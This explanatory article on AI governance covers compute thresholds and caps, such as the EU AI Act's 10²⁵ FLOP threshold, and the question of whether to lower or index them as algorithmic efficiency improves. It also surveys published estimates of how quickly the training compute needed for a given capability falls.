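# Lowering or Indexing AI Compute Limits as Algorithms Become More Efficient

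## Training compute, thresholds and algorithmic efficiency

A compute limit attaches legal consequences to the amount of computation a developer uses to train an AI model. The best-known is in the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models once training exceeds 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Some researchers have proposed much stricter limits, up to an international ban on training above a certain size. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. One remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

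### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week.

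The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A capability evaluation tests what the trained model can do, for example with graduate-level science questions or a check for skills that would help someone make a weapon.

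For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula 6PD, P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. The six is there because training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Meta's Llama 405B has 405 billion parameters, and *Dion* (2025) gives its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

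The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include this formula and a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Estimates from the two methods can be checked against each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips for Llama 405B. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and language model training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak. At an assumed 40%, the cluster would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is consistent with the two to four months that the study gives as the normal length of a large run.

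Sources disagree about what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning typically added around 1% when they wrote and because developers would otherwise have to re-measure every modified version. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including samples the developer later discards, but excludes failed experiments and capability evaluations. It accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. The broader count suits recent models better, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

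### Why regulators use it

The main advantage of a compute threshold over tests of the finished model is that a regulator can apply it earlier. A developer has to secure chips and funding before a large training run starts, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The regulator can therefore impose duties, such as protecting the model from theft, while training is still under way.

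Training compute also helps predict what a model will be able to do. Empirical scaling laws relate compute to loss, a model's average error in prediction, and lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. For a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit gets a worse model, which discourages evasion. The cost of compute also keeps small developers out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips cost roughly $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶.

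Outsiders can, in principle, check a developer's declared training compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Such checking has hardly begun. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has built an independent technical means of verifying them.

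Training compute is an imprecise indicator of risk because it correlates only loosely with loss, as loss does with capability and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and want regulators to use it as a first filter, then use capability evaluations to determine what a developer must do about a model that the filter catches.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

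A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or a ban applies. Most thresholds in force impose duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the AI Act, a revoked American executive order that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the emerging British code of practice. In all three, exceeding the threshold triggers obligations such as reporting. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size.

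A compute cap is a threshold above which training is forbidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements that include caps. Four give numbers, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and three of those four also set a lower threshold above which training needs a licence or monitoring. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a ban would target training and not a later stage. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

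The risks of changing a compute limit depend on whether it is a reporting threshold or a cap. If a reporting threshold is too low, some developers of harmless models have to fill in forms and run tests, but the regulator can then release them from further requirements. If a cap is too low, those models can't be built at all. If a cap is too high, it allows the models it was meant to prevent, and no later check stops them, because under a cap the regulator has to decide before there is a trained model to test.

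### How algorithms become more efficient

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Researchers often express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations to reach a certain loss and the new method needs C/f, the gain is f.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the past decade's efficiency gains, partly by training small models with and without particular innovations. The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, with the Transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel and underlies most of today's leading models. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower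 one. The gain therefore depends on the size of the training run, and any single figure for it holds only at one scale.

Training also became more efficient without new model designs, as developers learned to divide compute better between model size and training text. A budget of 6 × P × D operations can go into a larger model or more text, and in 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised favouring larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and the amount of text should grow in proportion, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction had improved efficiency by a factor of about 3.7 by 2023, assuming developers had been following the older advice.

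A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token, and compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute. Erben and colleagues advise counting only active parameters, so a regulator's compute figures would reflect this gain. By the formula above, the dense model took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and the mixture-of-experts model about 5.1 × 10²¹.

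Reported efficiency gains sometimes shrink when optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, are compared more carefully. *Muon* (2025) reports that its optimiser reaches a given loss with about half the FLOP of AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers with equal care and found that the fastest group, which includes Muon, was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

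### How a fixed limit erodes

The efficiency factor is the number by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is divided each year. With a factor of 3, an ability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take a third of that in a year. In general, an ability that needs C₀ now will need C₀ / gᵗ after t years, where g is the efficiency factor. Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because models with some worrying ability currently need that much, and then does not change it.

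| Years after the limit is set | Compute the ability needs (FLOP) | What a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken in year 0 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, a developer can produce the ability with about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, one twenty-seventh of the limit, and has no obligations to the regulator. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for that run would cost about $260,000 instead of $7 million, not counting any fall in the price of computing. The right-hand column matters more for a cap. A developer who stays just under 10²⁵ FLOP after three years can lawfully build what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Measurement error matters less, since the 30% margin the Commission allows equals about three months of progress at this rate.

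A factor of 3 per year is the low end of the published estimates, which reach 60 according to Barnett. Three years at 60 would reduce a training requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP to 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than two days' work for a single A100 at full speed. That forecast is hard to believe, but even a much lower rate would make a fixed limit ineffective within a few years. Comparisons between individual models are also an unreliable guide to the yearly rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that carelessly extrapolating from this one pair would imply a 5¹²-fold improvement per year.

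A fixed limit still catches some models as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so more of the largest training runs exceed the limit. The regulator's list can therefore grow even as more efficient methods let developers reach the original capability without exceeding the limit. Developers can also reduce training compute by using more computation when the model is in use. Ansari's *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which a capability that would take 10²⁶ training FLOP might need only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or generates many answers to each question. An efficiency factor that tracks only training does not account for this.

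Lawmakers can adjust the limit in three ways. They can write a schedule into the law that lowers the number by a set factor each year. They can let an agency decide, as the AI Act does by allowing the Commission to amend its threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours this approach because new techniques soon make any fixed number obsolete. Or they can state the limit in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a base year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the base year would count as 1.8 × 10²⁵ and exceed an unchanged limit of 10²⁵.

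## Deciding what the limit should hold constant

Whether a compute limit should fall or rise over time depends on what lawmakers want it to track. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a compromise between what should attract scrutiny and what a regulator can measure. Regulators can measure training compute, and lawmakers could use it to track a level of ability, closeness to the most advanced models, a manageable number of firms, or a level of risk.

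### Four aims

If the aim is to hold AI ability constant, the limit has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. Barnett argues that governments must lower the limit once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

A limit that keeps a fixed distance from the most advanced models has to rise, because the largest training runs keep growing. Regulators might choose this kind of limit because nobody yet knows what the newest models can do, so they should look at those first. Heim and Koessler describe a rule that would raise the limit automatically by setting it at the compute used to train the largest model so far, or at a tenth of that amount. The regulator would need to know the size of that training run but wouldn't need to know anything about algorithms.

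Keeping the number of regulated firms constant also requires a rising limit. According to figures Heim and Koessler cite, the amount of AI computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so more firms can afford a training run of any given size. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few systems. Lawmakers can partly achieve this by stating the limit in money. Later versions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, added a test of $100 million in training costs. Dean Ball, a critic of compute thresholds, points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that such a test raises the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper.

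For now, this aim and the previous one call for similar limits. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that a limit set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. The two aims would call for different limits if many more firms began training at the frontier.

The remaining aim is to hold risk constant given how well society can defend itself, so the limit could rise or fall. A model that finds software flaws does less harm once defenders have used similar models to fix them, but more harm if the number of capable attackers grows.

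The table starts each limit at 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes an efficiency factor of 3, the 2.1-year doubling in computing per dollar, and leading training runs that grow fourfold a year.

| Years | Constant ability (FLOP) | Constant training budget (FLOP) | Constant distance from the largest runs (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
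| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

The limit that follows the largest training runs grows twelvefold each year relative to the limit that follows ability, so after three years it is more than 1,700 times as high. If a law doesn't state its aim, the regulator therefore can't be sure even whether to raise or lower the limit.

The European threshold already has this problem. The AI Act is aimed at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving group, so the threshold should move with the frontier. Yet the clause letting the Commission amend it mentions algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. In 2023, the year Kumar and Manning give for the Act's adoption, the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs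 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Keeping the Act's 10²⁵ threshold at a fifth of the largest run would raise it to 2 × 10²⁶ today, while keeping it at the same level of ability would lower it to 3.7 × 10²³ if algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

A dispute in the United States involves the same choice. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a draft bill by the AI company Anthropic that would classify models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems. He predicts that it will "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and complains that the cutoff is about one-hundredth of the compute used for the leading models. These objections concern the number of firms covered and the distance from the frontier, and neither addresses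 what 10²⁵ FLOP can now produce. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 10²⁵ FLOP now achieves what took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, which is about five times the compute used to train Gemini Ultra.

### Why efficiency can push a limit either way

Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress gives regulators reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. Lowering it at the pace of progress keeps it matched to a given level of capability. But the same progress lets more people reach that capability, so regulators also have reason to raise the threshold, to avoid covering start-ups and academic groups that would find the duties hard to bear and to limit how many developers they must oversee.

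Heim and Koessler treat cheaper hardware separately from algorithmic improvements. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the run still produces the same model. A regulator who raises the threshold because chips have become cheaper therefore accepts more risk in exchange for less work. Heim and Koessler suspect that the AI Act's drafters misunderstood this when they listed hardware efficiency beside algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold.

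Better knowledge could also lead regulators to raise the limit, a consideration Heim and Koessler put first. Regulators impose duties on large models because they might be dangerous. If tests show that models of a certain size pose little risk, regulators can raise the limit and concentrate on larger ones.

For these reasons they regard the efficiency factor as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold need fall. A simple formula illustrates the point. Suppose society's defences improve so that each year it can safely live with models of d times as much effective compute. To hold risk constant, a limit that starts at T₀ should after t years be

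T₀ × (d / g)ᵗ

where g is the efficiency factor. If defences don't improve, d is 1 and the limit falls at the full rate. If g is 3 and d is 2, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP falls to 3 × 10²⁵ in three years, about eight times as high as the limit that holds ability constant. If d is 3, the limit stays where it is, and with any higher value it rises.

The upper limit no longer holds if the world becomes more dangerous in other ways. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that malicious actors may become more numerous or more able to use AI. In that case d is below 1, and the threshold has to fall faster than algorithms improve. Progress in post-training also requires a faster fall if the efficiency factor covers only pretraining. They cite estimates that post-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and suggest that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower as a buffer against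 future techniques. Heim and Koessler consider estimates of AI risk still highly immature, so a regulator cannot calculate d with any confidence and has to rely on a judgement about society's defences when letting the limit fall more slowly than g.

### What happens if the limit stays put

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that American developers obtain a regulator's approval before they train and deploy the largest models, much as aircraft makers do for a new type of plane. It argues that a static threshold would miss dangerous models that have become cheap to train and would cover more firms than the regulator can handle.

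The argument combines two trends. The compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, and the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Together they cut the cost of reaching a given ability about fourfold a year. *Certified Safe* puts the cost of a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ FLOP at over $150 million in 2024, $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The regulator would want to lower the threshold to catch these models, but also to raise it to keep its workload manageable.

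The argument that a static threshold will miss capable models is stronger than the argument that it will overwhelm the regulator. A developer who gets the ability for $1 million will have used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the regulator won't be told about the model. The price of 10²⁶ FLOP itself falls only as chips improve, from $150 million to about $38 million in four years. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 8,000 years to perform that many operations. *Certified Safe* warns that unless the threshold rises, the agency will be regulating anyone with a few $30,000 chips, but this applies to a threshold that is lowered as algorithms become more efficient. Under a static threshold, the regulator's list grows more slowly, and it grows mainly because developers spend more on training each year.

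The remedies in *Certified Safe* include letting the agency raise or lower the threshold and creating a system of tiers, with simple reporting at the bottom and full certification at the top. With tiers, a regulator could lower the reporting threshold as models need less compute to reach a given level of ability, while raising the certification threshold as the largest runs grow. Small developers of newly capable models would then have to report them but would not face the stricter checks.

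### Whether any number can track risk

Some critics see a more basic problem than which way to move the limit. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. Hard thresholds work for stable quantities such as birth weight, but in AI, small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years, and Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

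These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because parameters are only one factor in 6PD, and a small model trained on a great deal of text may have used a lot of compute. And if small models improve at a steady rate, a regulator can lower the limit at that rate. Irregular progress is the more serious difficulty. Hooker points out that scaling laws reliably predict only loss, while particular abilities often appear erratically as models grow. Writing code has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other skills haven't. A limit that falls smoothly could therefore suit one danger but be far too high or too low for another.

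In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Ball objects that a threshold gives AI developers one more reason to economise on compute, which they already want to do. He contrasts them with banks, which generally want to grow even though American law applies stricter rules to larger ones. In his view, if regulators raise the threshold with the frontier, small developers will soon reach the same capabilities unsupervised, and if they leave it at 10²⁶ FLOP, it will eventually cover much of the industry.

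Extra computation when a model is used makes the number even less reliable, although *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that the gains from it may level off without further research. A regulator could count this computation too, but a model's legal status would then depend on how someone was using it.

Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5% to 10%, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty relative to median income. This would give regulators a predictable share of models to study, but it would also exempt at least 90% of models however dangerous they all became, so it can't hold ability or risk constant.

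Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without a filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

This answers half of the objection, since harmless models above the threshold get tested and released from further duties. But algorithmic progress produces dangerous models below the threshold, and these never get tested. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP on other grounds, including its number of users. Transformer explicitly leaves open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long term.

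### Whether the reply works for a cap

Under a cap, regulators use compute alone to decide whether a developer may build a model, and they have no later test results to correct that decision. Transformer calls it "foolish" to rely on compute alone when deciding whether a developer may deploy a model, and a cap is more restrictive than a ban on deployment. Heim and Koessler's general rule also counts against a cap, because they want crude measures of risk to trigger the less burdensome and less definitive requirements.

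They allow an exception where a threshold is so high that it affects only a few well-resourced companies. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP might qualify at first, since they estimate that the chips for such a run cost about $70 million. But if the cap is lowered to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three years to hold ability constant, the chips for a run at the limit cost about $2.6 million at the same prices, and less than $1 million if computing per dollar keeps improving. The ban then affects far more developers, so the exception no longer justifies it.

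A cap also can't be tied to the largest training run. If no one may train above the largest run so far, that run remains the largest, and the cap stays the same while algorithms improve. Holding the number of regulated firms constant doesn't help either, because no firm is supposed to train above a cap. The remaining options are to hold ability or risk constant, and both require some knowledge of what models can do.

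*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours using compute thresholds to pause AI development, suggests getting that knowledge from evaluations. It argues that evaluations can't be the main trigger for a pause, because some risks are unknown, but that regulators can use them to recalibrate the threshold over time. In practice, regulators would test models trained below the current cap and use the results to set the next one. The tests would improve the general level of the cap but wouldn't correct its mistakes about individual models, so a government that adopts a cap has to accept forbidding some harmless models in order to prevent dangerous ones.

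## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

Any rule that lowers a compute limit as algorithms improve needs a figure for the efficiency factor g. Researchers often give a halving time instead, the number of months in which the compute requirement falls by half. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of

g = 2^(12/h)

A halving time of eight months means 1.5 halvings a year, so efficiency improves by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. A halving time of six months gives a yearly factor of 4, three months gives 16, and two months gives 64. When halving times are short, an error of one month can change the yearly factor fourfold.

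Researchers usually infer the factor from models that different developers trained in different years and at different sizes. Newer models tend to use both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. One approach compares models that predict text equally well, and another compares models with equal benchmark scores.

### Holding prediction error constant

The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, which predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters P and its training tokens D:

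L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because even an ideal model can't predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from using a finite model and finite text, and they shrink as P and D grow. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data.

This formula treats a model from 2014 and a model from 2023 as equals if they have the same size and the same amount of text. To bring in time, Ho and colleagues replaced P and D with effective quantities that grow every year even when the real ones stay the same:

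P_eff = P × e^(u(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(v(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a base year. The rates u and v describe how quickly developers learn to get more out of each parameter and each token. Fitting the formula to many models gives estimates of both. Because training compute is about 6 × P × D, the savings multiply, and the efficiency factor is e^(u+v). If the parameters needed for a given loss halve every 24 months and the tokens needed halve every 12 months, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 1.41 × 2 = 2.8 in a year, so it halves every 8 months.

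Ho and colleagues gathered data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests. About 231 models had all the necessary information, including a loss on one of three standard collections of text (two from Wikipedia, plus the Penn Treebank). They tried around 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months for 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They round this to 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14, which is equivalent to improving by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

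That interval understates the uncertainty because it was calculated as if the preferred formula were correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions of the formula, the central estimate barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. This means efficiency could be growing by a factor of anywhere from 1.6 to 256 per year. The long-run total is also an extrapolation. The estimated rate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023, but the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain.

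A researcher using this method needs each model's size, training text and date. Somebody also has to run every model on the same test text to measure its loss. The method is simple and needs no capability evaluations, but loss is only a rough guide to the abilities that worry regulators.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a more direct measurement of the same kind. Contributors compete to train a small model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, considers the contest a valuable source of data because every record comes with full documentation, but warns that contestants tune their methods to the benchmark. Contestants can also improve their times by making faster use of the chips, which doesn't necessarily reduce the number of operations. And because the model is small, the results can't show how much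 compute the same methods would save in a large run.

### Holding a benchmark score constant

Benchmarks are closer to what regulators care about, but each one is useful only for a short time. Early models get almost nothing right and later ones get almost everything right, so a single benchmark can't rank models over many years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links benchmarks through the models evaluated on more than one of them. It assigns each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%.

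The next step relates a model's capability score S to its training compute C:

S = k × ln C + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a developer could keep S constant while ln C fell by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 a year. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold a year.

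This estimate relies on only 12 Llama models. Using the Llama 2 generation alone gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range across generations is 1 to 50. The central estimate also rises to 9 if the trend follows the models with the best methods at each date rather than those with the highest capability.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, used a simpler method that needs no estimate of k. Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from the research group Epoch AI's database. For each of a series of scores, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through those models to see how fast the compute needed fell. The data run from March 2023 to September 2025.

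The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, a halving time of about three months. The weighted average of the lines is 57, which Scher rounds to 60, a halving time of about two months. The individual lines range from a factor of 2.1 for a score of 50 to almost 30,000 for a score of 45. The line for 45 starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same band about a week later with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, but nobody had made that much algorithmic progress in a week. After a critic objected to such cases, Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B and reran the analysis. The average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

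A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also points to a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 40 times a year or more. The newer model reasons at length, which makes it more expensive to run and offsets part of the saving in training. But the versions without post-training were about equally capable, so reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain.

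Both methods require capability evaluations of every model in the data, and new benchmarks as models master the old ones. Ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge are enough, so a regulator who wanted only the efficiency factor could use published scores and wouldn't have to test models for dangerous skills.

### Why the estimates disagree

Anson Ho's best guess, after reviewing the available estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Barnett's range of 3 to 60 draws on this review, the 2024 study and Scher's analysis.

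| Source | What it holds constant | Gains it covers | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss | Pretraining | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 (5 to 14) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | Mostly pretraining | 6 (1 to 50) | 4.6 |
| Scher, median and average | Average of ten benchmarks | Pretraining and post-training | 16 and 57 | 3 and 2.1 |
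| Scher, overall judgement | Several kinds of evidence | Pretraining and post-training | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, overall judgement | Several kinds of evidence | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.6 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out post-training, and their data end before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought the equivalent of a tenfold reduction in compute on science and mathematics tests. An estimate that includes reasoning models should therefore be higher, but it may be too high, because benchmark scores reflect every stage of training while public compute figures mostly cover pretraining. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most models in the data, but some, such as Grok 4, used far more.

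Scher also distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most advanced models at a given level of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure and probably faster, since followers know the ability is achievable and can learn from the leader's methods or train on its outputs.

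A reporting threshold that aims to hold ability constant should fall at the catch-up rate, because it has to cover anyone who reproduces the ability. For a cap, the catch-up rate may be too high. Much of today's catching up depends on distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. If a cap works, nobody trains new models above it for others to imitate. Epoch AI points out that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it doesn't let a developer go beyond that level with the same maximum compute. Developers could still imitate models from before the cap, so the catch-up rate would continue to apply to those models' abilities.

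Distillation can make savings look very large. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate for this reason. Scher includes them, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones. Scher's choice suits a regulator who wants to know what a developer can build today. Distilled models are also hard to exclude, because outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled.

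Better data may account for much of the measured progress. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of it, since developers have moved from unfiltered web pages to filtered text and synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would imply a gain of about a million, and Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design could explain so much. The source of the saving doesn't matter for a limit that holds ability constant, but a regulator who counts the compute spent on generating synthetic data, as the European Commission does, will find a smaller saving than one who doesn't.

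The result of the 2024 study also depends on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and Ho accepts in the review that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Whitfill and two colleagues later estimated the rate at 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Benchmark-based estimates have a different bias, which makes newer models look more efficient than they are. Developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and recent tests include tasks, such as using software tools, that nobody trained older models to do.

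Some estimates agree closely but measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three: the 2024 study's halving time of 8 months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (a halving time of 6 months), and an estimate of threefold a year from falling prices (about 7.5 months). But the price-based figure measures the cost of using a model, so it doesn't confirm an estimate for training one.

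The evidence supports an estimate of several times a year, but not a much more precise one. A rate of 3 times a year is probably too low for a limit that should account for post-training. Even a commenter who called Scher's method unreliable forecast that the compute needed for one high benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. On the other hand, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3, and the margin by which it beats GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge implies a rate of only 2 to 5 times a year. Over three years, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at the high end.

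### Gains that depend on the size of the run

These estimates each use a single number to express progress for training runs of every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the savings grow with the size of the run. In small runs, the innovations they measured or took from the literature accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study. Part of the reason is that innovations overlap. Multiplying the savings from separate changes predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

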